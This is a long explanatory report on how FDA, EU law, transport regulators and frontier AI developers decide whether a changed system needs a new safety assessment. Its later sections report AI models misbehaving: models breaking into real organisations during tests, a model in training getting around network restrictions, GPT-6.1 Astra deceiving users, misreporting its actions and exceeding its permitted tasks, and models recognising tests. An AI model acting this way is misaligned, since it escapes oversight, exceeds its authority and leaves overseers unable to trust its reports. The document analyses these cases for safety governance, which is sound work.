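The warning letter does not use the phrase "letter to file". But MedTech Dive, a trade news site, reported in 2023 that William Blair analysts, after speaking to iRhythm's management, said the company considered a letter to file appropriate. When FDA later cleared a set of changes to the device, iRhythm described them as "previously made via letter to file", according to MedTech Dive.

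The letter also covers changes to hardware and built-in software, which FDA said raised new risks and needed new tests. iRhythm's marketing described the device as suitable for high-risk patients, although FDA had not cleared it for them. For some other changes, the company had given FDA too little information to tell whether they needed a 510(k).

FDA also checked iRhythm's arithmetic in several health hazard evaluations, which estimate how likely a known problem is to injure someone. In one, a mistake had led the company to rate a risk as low when it was medium under its own rules. Letters to file often depend on internal risk assessments, which can be wrong even when a company follows a written procedure.

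The most serious harm in the letter involved a different problem, which was that the device stopped transmitting after 100 patient-triggered or 500 automatically detected events. The instructions for doctors did not include this limit. FDA found related complaints, including two deaths and significant irregular rhythms that had not reached doctors. FDA did not link the deaths to the 2019 algorithm change, so they are not evidence that the change injured anyone.

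FDA cleared changes to iRhythm's patch and the wireless unit that transmits its data on 21 October 2024, after a 291-day review (FDA, 2024). In its public summary, iRhythm describes the technical differences, including a move from 2G to LTE mobile networks, as minor. It reports laboratory tests but no clinical testing. The summary does not mention the 2019 algorithm change, for which FDA had said clinical data was necessary, so the clearance doesn't show whether FDA later changed its mind.

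The clearance also does not show that the letters to file were right. A maker who writes one has to judge whether a change could significantly affect safety, while FDA clears a device after reviewing the evidence and finding the changed device substantially equivalent. A change that turns out to be harmless may still have needed a new 510(k).

iRhythm (2024) announced a second clearance on 30 October, for design changes and new labelling that addressed the concerns in the warning letter. The device had stayed on the market throughout. The company also postponed its application for the next model, the Zio MCT, until the third quarter of 2025, as MedTech Dive reported. In August 2026, StockStory's *The top 5 analyst questions from iRhythm's Q2 earnings call* still listed the warning letter as unresolved and the Zio MCT as awaiting clearance.

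The inspection came nearly three years after the algorithm change, and the warning letter almost a year after that. Possible penalties such as seizure, an injunction and fines may make companies more careful, but they come too late for patients who have already used a faulty version. MedTech Dive reported that FDA made a similar accusation against Abbott in late 2022 over design changes to a heart disease test. Two warning letters are not enough to estimate how often companies misjudge such changes, because that would require counting letters to file, which aren't published.

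### Approving changes in advance

A developer who retrains a model every few months would have to submit one 510(k) after another. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* reports that the number of AI devices authorised by FDA grew from fewer than 100 in 2018 to more than 1,247 by mid-2025. If each had one significant update a year, FDA would receive over 1,200 more applications annually.

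A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets a device maker carry out planned changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. The maker submits the plan with the application for the device, and FDA reviews both. FDA issued its final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024.

*Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from SAGES, an American surgeons' society, lists three required parts: a description of the modifications, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. For the stroke program, they might contain the following:

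| Part of the plan | Possible contents |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Retraining on more adult emergency scans from the scanner models that FDA has already reviewed, with the same new version for every hospital |
| Modification protocol | How to choose and diagnose the new scans, how to keep test patients out of the training data, which results count as a pass, and how to install the update and inform users |
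| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change, such as more false alarms delaying unflagged scans, and how the protocol controls those risks |

Some changes suit a plan better than others. *Predetermined Change Control Plans* gives better performance after retraining, new inputs and compatibility with other hardware or software as examples of suitable changes. The maker should also say whether it will install changes automatically or manually, and whether they will be the same everywhere. A model that adapts itself to each hospital would need a protocol for checking every local version.

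Under the plan above, the developer could retrain version A to make version B without asking FDA again. But version B found only 94% of strokes in the earlier example. If the plan required at least 95%, the developer could not release version B under the plan, and could not lower the target without going back to FDA. Using the program on children's scans would fall outside the plan, so the developer would have to follow the ordinary rules for changes.

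Advance approval removes one of the main weaknesses of a letter to file, because the developer has to set the pass mark, and someone outside the company has to accept it, before the result is known. But FDA approves the method and doesn't examine each new version. If the test set contains too few strokes of a rare kind, or the scoring script undercounts missed strokes, that flaw will affect every update under the plan. A good protocol should limit how many candidate models the developer may test.

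### How one authorised plan worked

Fibresolve is a program that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Its developer has updated it under a plan that FDA authorised along with the original device. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes the rules for the update. Before release, the new version had to be non-inferior to the old one in patient subgroups. It also had to reach the same preset targets for overall sensitivity and specificity as the original. No patient could appear in both the training data and the final test.

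Testing a new version against a fixed target takes far fewer cases than testing whether it is worse than an earlier version. Suppose the stroke program's plan requires 95% confidence that a new version finds at least 95% of strokes. If the version really finds 97%, a test with about 630 strokes has an 80% chance of meeting that requirement. The developer needed about 9,900 strokes for the same chance of showing that a version as good as version A was no more than half a percentage point worse.

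However, an update can meet a fixed target and still perform worse than an earlier version. If version A found 99% of strokes, a version that found 97% would miss three times as many and could still pass. Subgroup comparisons like those in the Fibresolve plan could reveal some of this decline, as long as the baseline stays fixed over many updates.

Fibresolve shows that a developer can carry out an update under such a plan, but one device can't show whether the plans catch harmful updates in general. The public also can't examine most of the detail, because FDA publishes summaries of its decisions while the full plan normally stays in the company's application. A hospital might learn that its supplier may retrain the program, but not how large a performance loss the plan allows in each subgroup.

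### The EU AI Act's threshold

The EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to carry out a conformity assessment, which checks that a system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, data quality and human oversight. They must repeat it after a "substantial modification". Under Article 3(23), this is a change after the system goes on sale or into use that meets two conditions:

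- The provider (the company responsible for the system) did not foresee or plan the change in the first conformity assessment.
- The change affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it.

Under Article 43(4), the exemption for planned changes covers systems that continue to learn after release. At the first assessment, the provider has to define the planned changes to the system and its performance, and describe them in the technical documentation. This works much like a PCCP, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the description must be. A description such as "retraining on new scans" might cover almost any version of the stroke program, while a list of permitted scanners, data sources and minimum results would limit what the developer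 could do.

If the developer had not planned version B at the first assessment, releasing it would count as a substantial modification only if it affected compliance or changed the program's purpose. Using it on children's scans would clearly change the purpose. It is harder to judge whether the retraining affected compliance, because the developer has to test version B's accuracy before deciding whether it needs a new assessment. Anyone else would therefore examine the developer's change-impact argument only if the developer concluded from it that a new assessment was needed.

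A medical device also has to meet the EU's separate law on medical devices, whose rules on changes don't use the same concept. An update could therefore need a new assessment under one law but not the other. The developer would normally have to discuss the update with a notified body, a private organisation that governments authorise to assess products. For most other high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications, the provider carries out the assessment itself, so a new assessment means more work and documentation but not necessarily an independent reviewer.

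National authorities can ask for the documentation, order a provider to correct or withdraw a system, and impose fines. The maximum fine for breaching a provider's duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A hospital that retrained the program itself could become its legal provider, because Article 25 gives the provider's duties to anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system.

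The EU's Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI in products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices. Most systems on the market before the date that applies to them must comply only if their design later changes significantly. A company could therefore sell an existing version under the old rules for years, which gives it a reason to describe any later update as minor.

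### One third of the original training compute

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots. Many companies fine-tune these models for their own products. In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission proposed that such a company becomes the provider of a general-purpose model itself if its modification uses more than one third of the computing power used to train the original.

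If the company can't find out or estimate the original amount, it instead uses a third of 10²³ calculations for an ordinary general-purpose model, or a third of 10²⁵ for a model that falls under the Act's stricter rules on systemic risk. The company makes the estimate, and the Commission's AI Office can ask for the information behind it. The guidelines aren't binding, and the Commission acknowledged that few modifications would reach the threshold at first.

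A rough calculation shows how high the threshold is. When a developer trains all of a model's weights, the computing power needed grows in proportion to the amount of text. If the original training used 15 trillion tokens, a company would have to fine-tune the model on more than 5 trillion tokens to cross the threshold. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples and made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to those examples. At 500 tokens each, 6,000 examples would total 3 million tokens, about one five-millionth of the 15 trillion.

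The Commission uses the computing-power threshold to decide who has to document the model, not to measure risk, for which it would be poorly suited. An ordinary provider's duties after a modification cover only the modification, such as a description of the new training data. A company below the threshold may still have to meet the rules for high-risk systems if it uses the model for a high-risk purpose. The original developer remains responsible for its own later versions, however little computing power they need. The EU's Code of Practice and California's SB 53 cover how developers of the most capable models reassess their risks.

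### Cars, trains and aircraft

Older industries combine these designs. Under UN Regulation 156, an authority approves a car maker's process for managing software updates, and the maker then uses that process to assess each update. European railway companies judge for themselves whether a change is significant. Aircraft makers must classify changes as minor or major.

| Rule | Who decides | Evidence | Who sees it | If the decision is wrong |
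|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 156 | The car maker, using a process that an authority has certified | A record of each update and the systems it affects | The approval authority, in audits or when the maker applies to extend an approval | The authority can withdraw the certificate or require corrections |
| EU railway safety method | The company that proposes the change | A written justification, and a full risk assessment if the change is significant | An independent assessor for significant changes, and the national safety authority when it inspects | The safety authority can require action or restrict the company's permission to operate |
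| EU aviation rules | The aviation authority, or a design company that it has approved | The classification and the data that show compliance | The authority for most major changes, and in audits for minor ones approved by the company | The authority can reclassify the change, order repairs or limit the company's powers |

A car maker's certificate under Regulation 156 lasts at most three years. For every update, the maker checks whether it affects a system covered by the vehicle's official approval, adds or alters a function, or interferes with anything else the car needs to drive safely. If the update affects the approval, the maker has to apply for an extension or a new approval before releasing the update.

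The regulation also requires the car to have enough power to finish installing the update, and to return to the previous version or enter a safe state if the update fails. The maker gives the software behind each approved system an identification number, which an inspector can read from the vehicle to check whether the car's software matches the official approval. A hospital can use a checksum in a similar way to check which version of the stroke program it has.

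The railway rule, in EU Regulation 402/2013, gives companies six criteria for judging a change that affects safety:

- how serious the consequences of a failure could be
- how new the technology is
- how complex the change is
- whether the company can monitor the system afterwards
- whether it can reverse the change
- how the change adds to recent ones that the company judged not to be significant

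The last criterion serves the same purpose as FDA's comparison with the last cleared device. The criteria would favour treating version B of the stroke program as significant. A failure could cause permanent disability, nobody can trace the effects of retraining inside the model, and missed strokes may go unnoticed for days or weeks. The hospital could reinstall version A, but that would not help patients whose treatment had already been delayed. The regulation gives no scores or weights for the criteria, so two companies could apply them to the same update and reach different decisions.

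Aviation authorities use a stricter default. They classify a change as minor only if it has no appreciable effect on the aircraft's weight, balance, strength, reliability or operation, or on anything else that affects airworthiness. All other changes are major. A design company with the right approval can classify changes and approve minor ones itself, while the authority examines most major ones. For some of the largest changes, the aircraft maker must meet current safety requirements instead of those that applied when the authority first approved the design.

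The European guidance goes further for software whose failure could have catastrophic or hazardous effects. Any change to the program code normally counts as major unless it only varies a parameter within a range that engineers have already verified. If the stroke program were aircraft software of this kind, moving its flagging threshold within a verified range could count as minor. Retraining would also change only numbers, but nobody has verified the range of possible combinations of those numbers, so version B would count as major.

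## How frontier AI developers reuse earlier risk assessments

In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a risk report on its Claude models. By the end of June it had released three more models: Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8, and a model it sold in two versions, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. For each release, it had to decide how much of its earlier risk assessment still applied. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier developers, face this decision several times a year, and they have mostly written their own rules for it.

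METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve companies' policies on severe harms from AI models, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, attacking computer networks or working against the developer's instructions. Companies typically evaluate a model during training, before release and after release. This schedule doesn't specify how much a model has to change before the next full evaluation.

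### "Notably more capable"

Version 2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary rules on severe risks, took effect in October 2024. It required a comprehensive assessment of any model that was "notably more capable" than the last one to have had such an assessment. A model met this description in either of two cases:

- Automated tests in fields relevant to the risks showed a gain equivalent to at least four times the effective compute.
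- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other ways of drawing out a model's abilities had accumulated.

Effective compute combines the computing power used for training with the efficiency of the training method. Suppose a new model uses twice the computing power of the old one, and a better method makes each calculation worth 1.5 of the old ones. Its effective compute is 2 × 1.5 = 3 times as high, which is below the limit. The policy measured the second condition in calendar time because Anthropic had no better way to measure what fine-tuning adds.

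Anthropic relied on this rule in August 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4.1 about eleven weeks after Opus 4. It explained in an addendum to Opus 4's system card (the document that describes a model's safety tests) that Opus 4.1 met neither condition, so the policy required no further testing. Anthropic ran some automated tests anyway and kept the safeguards it had adopted for Opus 4.

The rule has a sound baseline because it compares each model with the last one that had a full assessment, which may be several releases back. But both conditions measure ability, or time as a proxy for it. The fine-tuning on flawed code that made GPT-4o give malicious answers would have fallen far below both limits.

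Google DeepMind began with a similar rule. The first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from 2024, aimed for an evaluation at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. The framework also uses early-warning tests, with alert thresholds set below the dangerous level of ability. The gap between the two must be large enough to cover any progress before the next test. If the alert is at 60 points, the danger begins at 80 and models gain 5 points a month, testing every three months leaves enough room. At 10 points a month, a model that scored 59 on one test could reach 89 by the next.

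Since September 2025, Google DeepMind has required a safety case review before it releases a model that reaches one of its critical capability levels. It has extended these reviews to large internal deployments of models with advanced abilities in machine-learning research.

### Risk reports every few months

Version 3 of Anthropic's policy, in force since February 2026, relies on periodic Risk Reports. The blogger Zvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that these appear every three to six months and describe the company's overall risk. If Anthropic releases a model between reports that is "significantly more capable" than those already covered, it must publish a discussion of how the model's capabilities and propensities (what it tends to do) change the analysis. The old trigger did not include propensities.

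Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) shows how one assessment can cover many models. To assess the risk of AI automating research and development (R&D), Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic concluded from this that the risk from Opus 4.6 "or less capable Anthropic models" was very low.

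The evidence for that conclusion was thin. Opus 4.6 scored so highly on most of the autonomy tests that they could no longer measure its limits, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR (2026) found that the survey summary had counted one missing answer as a negative one. On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with "very low". Later evidence showed that Opus 4.6 could not do research in some key fields, so the conclusion may well have been right. Until then, however, Anthropic's assessment of every weaker model it covered by comparison with Opus 4.6 depended on the same survey.

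Mythos Preview was clearly more capable than Opus 4.6, so it needed its own risk discussion. On 7 April, Anthropic published a *System Card* (2026) with a section on how the model affects the last Risk Report, along with a separate risk update. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* argues that this was later than the policy required. The dispute is over when the model first counted as publicly deployed. Anthropic treats the 7 April announcement as the release.

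Opus 4.8 followed in May and was easier to fit into the existing analysis. Anthropic tested it for dangerous knowledge of biology and chemistry, ability to automate research, and misalignment. The *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 concluded that the model "does not advance the capability frontier" beyond the company's most capable model. Anthropic based this comparison on the tests rather than on the model's name or size.

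The June release raised a different problem because Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic (2026) added filters to Fable 5 that block tasks in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity. A rule based on capability would treat the two the same, but evidence that Fable 5 is safe because its filters work doesn't show that Mythos 5 is safe without them.

### Two unreleased models and a higher rating

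The next Risk Report, published on 14 August 2026, is 186 pages long and covers the period to 15 July. It discloses two newer models, which Anthropic calls Model 1 and Model 2. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* reports that Model 2 is the more capable of the two, and that Anthropic's staff already use it heavily to write software and automate engineering work. Anthropic considers it a "noticeable improvement" on Mythos 5, though a smaller step than Mythos Preview was. The company has no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

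Unreleased models may need as much attention as released ones. In its main argument about misalignment, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that internal use is more likely than external use to lead to a catastrophe. Employees may give a model access to the company's code and computers, which the public can't do. The argument covers Mythos 5 and Model 2 together. All other models, presumably including Model 1, share a section of about a page.

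A central claim in the argument is that severe misalignment which the company doesn't know about, and which affects the model's behaviour everywhere, is "very unlikely". Four supporting claims show where Anthropic reuses earlier evidence:

| Basis of the supporting claim | How likely is unknown, pervasive misalignment? | Source of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Experience with earlier Anthropic models | Unlikely | Record of old versions |
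| Experience with adversarially designed training | Somewhat unlikely | Earlier work on training |
| The training processes used for these models | Somewhat unlikely | Examination of the change |
| The alignment assessment | Unlikely | Tests of the new models |

The conclusion is stronger than any of its four supports, so it is reasonable only if the supports are at least partly independent. Suppose the record of earlier models leaves a 10% chance that the new model has hidden misalignment, and the tests of the new model would miss half of such cases. A clean result lowers the chance to about 5.3%. A clean result from a second, independent check that is equally good lowers it to 2.7%. If the second check misses exactly the cases the first missed, the chance stays at 5.3%.

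Anthropic names two ways this could go wrong. Models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, which could undermine several kinds of evidence at once. Capabilities and propensities might also change suddenly with scale, which would make the record of earlier models a poor guide to Model 2.

The overall rating for this threat rose from "very low" to "low". Axios reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents in which its models, including Mythos 5, had broken into real organisations during misconfigured tests. In June, Anthropic had described Mythos 5's alignment risk as "very low" and corrected the system card's summary, which said "low" by mistake. The incidents dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency, so when Anthropic gave that rating, at least some of the evidence against it already existed but nobody had found it. A risk rating can therefore become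 outdated without any change to the model, and a developer who compared Model 2 only with Mythos 5's June rating would have started from a baseline that was too favourable.

The label "very low" also stayed the same through an earlier rise in risk. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk from that summer's models as very low but "not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview also rated the risk "very low" but said it was higher than for previous models.

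It is harder to tell whether the rating for automated research rose too. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes it as staying at "low", with less conviction than before, but METR's review gives February's rating as "very low". Anthropic also changed the threshold for this risk between the two reports, so a comparison would need both reports' evidence judged against both thresholds. Nor did the later Mythos 5 score higher than Mythos Preview on how far each model can substitute for researchers. Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* gives scores of 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 62.8% for Model 2.

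### Filters that were not running

A finding in the same report also undermined older assessments. Since May 2025, Anthropic has released its most capable models with classifiers, separate programs that block attempts to get help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations until April 2026. Anthropic made its February assessment of known chemical and biological weapons less favorable.

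Anthropic released Opus 4.1 during those eleven months, under the same safeguards as Opus 4. A comparison of the two would have correctly found no difference in the filters, but it would have missed the gap, which was already present in Opus 4. To find it, Anthropic would have had to check that the filters were working on every route to the model, including those that only contractors used. The contractors' conversations may have carried little risk, since the company knew who they were, but the safety argument had wrongly assumed that the filters were on for those conversations.

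### OpenAI's faster tests

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the counterpart of Anthropic's policy, in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that advances in reasoning let the company improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. OpenAI had therefore built automated tests that could keep up with these updates, and used expert "deep dives" to check that those tests measured the right things.

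OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each field it tracks, such as cybersecurity. A model that reaches High needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. An internal group of safety leaders reviews separate reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards, then makes recommendations. OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. The framework also covers small updates that unexpectedly increase a model's abilities, and changes in conditions of use that make an existing report inapplicable.

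An update below those limits can rely on the existing reports. This works for a risk that depends mainly on ability, provided the automated tests detect any unexpected rise in ability. Critics doubted that OpenAI was testing enough. The Decoder noted the new framework came shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews. Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of preparedness, said automation had helped the company strike "a good balance".

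In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. An assessment focused on release could not have prevented this, because the harm happened before release. In August, OpenAI paused some training and began to rewrite its Preparedness Framework, much of which dated from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

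OpenAI held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, and ran smaller ones to gather what it called "more evidence of alignment before proceeding", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Starting with smaller runs is cautious, but it also relies on a change-impact argument, because the developer has to assume that the results of a small run will resemble those of a large one. Anthropic's warning about sudden changes with scale applies here too.

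### A separate review for each stage

In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documents would amount to safety cases, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". It concedes that safety cases for AI will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of ability. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the debate about safety cases for frontier AI as "nascent".

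The guidelines concern training only. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some of them. Developers should remove faulty tasks that reward cheating, attack their own sandboxes with partly trained models to find gaps, and store tamper-proof records of what agents did. They should also track how often a model recognises a test, and set a level at which training must stop. This last rule addresses a weakness of regression tests, which is that a new version may score better only because it has become better at recognising them.

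OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review between stages. A review for one stage doesn't show that the model is safe in the next, even if the weights stay the same. During research, a model works in a sandbox without live internet access. Once employees start using it, they may connect it to the internet and to the company's messages and code, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Evidence that the sandbox holds is then of little use, and the safety argument depends much more on the model's own behaviour and on monitoring.

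The developer also has to update the argument when the monitoring changes. On 20 September, a model in training got around OpenAI's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the run. IT之家 reports that the company has since built a system that can stop further output within 35 seconds of an order. A person still has to give the order, so the total delay would be longer than 35 seconds.

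### A successor that failed

GPT-6.1 Astra was due in October 2026, a month after GPT-6 Astra. The name suggests a minor update. On 28 September, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model had not met the company's standards for safety and alignment.

The new model was less prone to what OpenAI calls laziness, or giving up when a task becomes difficult. But Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done. It also went beyond the tasks it had permission for without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar".

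The improvement and the failure may be related. Mint reports that OpenAI had to balance persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. A model that gives up easily will rarely look for a way around a restriction, but a more persistent one may try to get past it as it would any other obstacle. If the two are related, GPT-6 Astra behaved well partly because it gave up easily, a fault that the update repaired.

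If OpenAI had tested only for dangerous abilities, it might have extended GPT-6 Astra's approval to GPT-6.1 Astra. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) already included tests of whether the model obeyed restrictions and whether it deceived users, so OpenAI had a baseline for both. It also acted on the bad results and held GPT-6.1 Astra back, whereas it had overruled its testers' doubts about GPT-4o. The public evidence is mostly OpenAI's own statements, and one withheld model can't show how many unsafe updates such tests miss.

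OpenAI kept the base model for further training, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. In November it published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), with new assessments of biological, cyber and self-improvement abilities. The choice of baseline matters for this successor because a version that deceived users less often than GPT-6.1 Astra could still be worse than GPT-6 Astra, the last version OpenAI had approved for release.

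### The European route for similar models

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signing it is voluntary. Its chapter on safety and security lets a developer treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, separately for each severe risk. In outline, the developer needs to show the following:

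- The reference model has normally been through the full risk assessment, with an acceptable result, and the developer knows enough about how it was built and how it behaves.
- The developer doesn't foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on suitable lightweight benchmarks of dangerous ability, apart from a negligible margin.
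- No known difference in the models' design, abilities, propensities, conditions of use or safeguards is likely to increase the risk.

A developer who meets these conditions can skip some of the work, including evaluation of that risk by independent outsiders.

The conditions require much more than a model being "less capable". GPT-6.1 Astra would have failed the last condition for any risk that depends on deception or unauthorised actions, regardless of its benchmark scores. Under the Code, if the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or do the work it had skipped. A discovery like Anthropic's unused filters could raise the question of whether a reference model should keep its status.

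The margin on the benchmarks is harder to get right. Without one, a harmless model would almost never qualify. If a new model is as capable as the reference model and luck decides each comparison, the chance that it scores no higher on any of ten independent benchmarks is about 1 in 1,000. A generous margin would solve this, but it could allow a chain of models, each slightly more dangerous than its reference. The Code limits such chains by normally requiring a full assessment of the reference model itself. It also requires the developer to allow for measurement errors.

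Developers have to keep their safety reports to the EU up to date. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI will consider at least every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It will also revise a report if further training changes a model's abilities or new connections to other software increase the risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's released models and some internal uses in which a model might get around its overseers.

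### California's report for modified models

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, including those used for later fine-tuning by the developer. A developer must publish a transparency report with basic facts such as intended uses before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators.

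The law doesn't say how large a modification must be to require a transparency report. Each large developer must explain in its published safety framework how it decides. The public can therefore compare the company's rule with its later conduct, which is impossible with a letter to file. But a company that chooses a narrow rule will have to report on fewer updates. The requirement also applies only on release, so a model like Anthropic's Model 2 doesn't need a report while only employees use it. Large developers send summaries of their risk assessments for internal use to the state's emergency services office, and the public doesn't normally see these.

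### When "less capable" is a good reason

The argument from lower capability is strongest when the old model was safe because it couldn't do something harmful. If a capable model can't help a beginner make a biological weapon, even with its filters off and after experts have tried hard to get it to, a model that knows less and reasons less well probably can't either. The developer has to show that the new model is weaker in the relevant field, since a small model trained on biology papers could be better at this task despite being worse at almost everything else. Experts also need to try equally hard to get this help from both models.

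Most frontier models have become too capable for such a simple argument, so developers rely on propensities and safeguards as well. The chance of harm then depends on how often the model attempts something harmful, how often it is able to succeed, and how often the attempt gets past the safeguards. These invented figures show why lower ability may not be enough:

| Model | Attempts per million tasks | Able to succeed | Gets past the safeguards | Harmful results per million tasks |
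|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 100 | 50% | 10% | 5 |
| New model, less capable only | 100 | 25% | 10% | 2.5 |
| Less capable, but attempts harm more often | 400 | 25% | 10% | 10 |
| Less capable, with weaker safeguards | 100 | 25% | 40% | 10 |

Each of the new models is half as capable as the old one, but two of them do twice as much harm. A lower capability score therefore supports the old conclusion only if the developer has also compared the other two factors. Safeguards can weaken even if nobody changes them, for instance when a developer reuses a filter trained on English text with a new model that answers well in other languages.

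The reasoning fails for harm caused by mistakes, because a less capable system can make more of them. A less capable version of the stroke program would miss more strokes. A less capable chatbot may give worse medical advice, or fail to recognise malicious instructions hidden in a web page and follow them.

Some newer proposals still depend on general measures of ability. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI called for industry-wide thresholds that developers could cross only after showing that their safeguards were sufficient. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the company suggested setting common benchmarks with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity may help developers decide when a much stronger model needs stronger monitoring, but it would be a poor way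 to decide that a model hasn't changed. In Kaya's experiments with compressed models, compliance with harmful requests changed noticeably while prediction of ordinary text barely did.

### How small steps add up

Suppose a laboratory fully assesses one model and then releases four more, each with three times the effective compute of the one before. If it compares each new model only with its predecessor, none reaches a fourfold limit, although the last has 81 times the effective compute of the assessed model. The second new model would have triggered Anthropic's old rule, because it has nine times the effective compute of the assessed model.

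Even when the baseline for a model's ability is fixed, other changes can accumulate. One team might make the model slightly more persistent, another might connect it to more tools, and a third might reduce how many of its actions are monitored. If each change raises the risk by 30% and the effects multiply, the risk more than doubles (1.3³ ≈ 2.2), even if every team stayed within what its reviewer allowed. Somebody has to assess the combined system, as the FDA asks device makers to do when they make several changes at once.

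Broad labels make slow growth in risk harder to see. Suppose "very low" means a risk of up to 1 in 1,000, and the first model's risk is 0.2 in 1,000. If each later model raises the risk by half, the next three stay within the label, at 0.3, 0.45 and about 0.68 in 1,000. The fourth reaches 1.01 and moves to "low". A reader who saw only the labels would think the last update had caused the whole increase, although the risk had grown fivefold over four updates. A statement like the one in Anthropic's update for Mythos Preview, that the risk is higher than before, gives readers some warning. An estimated range would also show how close the risk is to the label's upper limit.

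### The case for testing in proportion

Developers have good reasons not to repeat a full risk assessment for every update. Expert time is scarce, and minor updates would take it away from models with new abilities. When Anthropic lengthened the interval between its assessments from three months to six in 2024, it did so partly to avoid rushed tests, which can underestimate what a model can do. Full assessments could also delay safety repairs. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic version of GPT-4o within days, but this could have taken weeks if it had needed a full assessment first.

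Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's stricter new requirements for training caused significant delays, and that its monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power used by the monitored work. According to Anews, OpenAI also says that its pause in September put it at a disadvantage to competitors, and gives this as one reason for standards that bind everyone.

These reasons justify cheaper tests for smaller changes, but not using ability alone to decide which changes are small. The automated tests that revealed GPT-6.1 Astra's problems presumably cost far less than a full assessment. A developer could test every version for deception, obedience and refusals, check that the safeguards work on every route to the model, and have experts examine the changes that these checks flag. It could also fully assess a random sample of updates, including those it considers harmless. If experts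 examined 20 randomly chosen updates that the quick checks had cleared and found no serious problems, the developer could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 14% of cleared updates have one. That limit is still high for catastrophic risks.

The developer also decides whether a change counts as small, and benefits from deciding that it does. Zvi reads version 3 of Anthropic's policy as a plan that the company can change at any time, and concludes that it depends on trust. He later praised the August report for disclosing alarming facts that Anthropic could have kept to itself, including the eleven months without filters.

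## Judging the finished argument against reviews, recalls and accidents

Medical device recalls give reviewers some idea of how updates go wrong, and so how sceptical to be before reading a change-impact argument. The FDA analysed 3,140 recalls from 1992 to 1998 and traced 242 (7.7%) to software failures. In 192 of those (79%), the defect came from a change the manufacturer made after first distributing the device.

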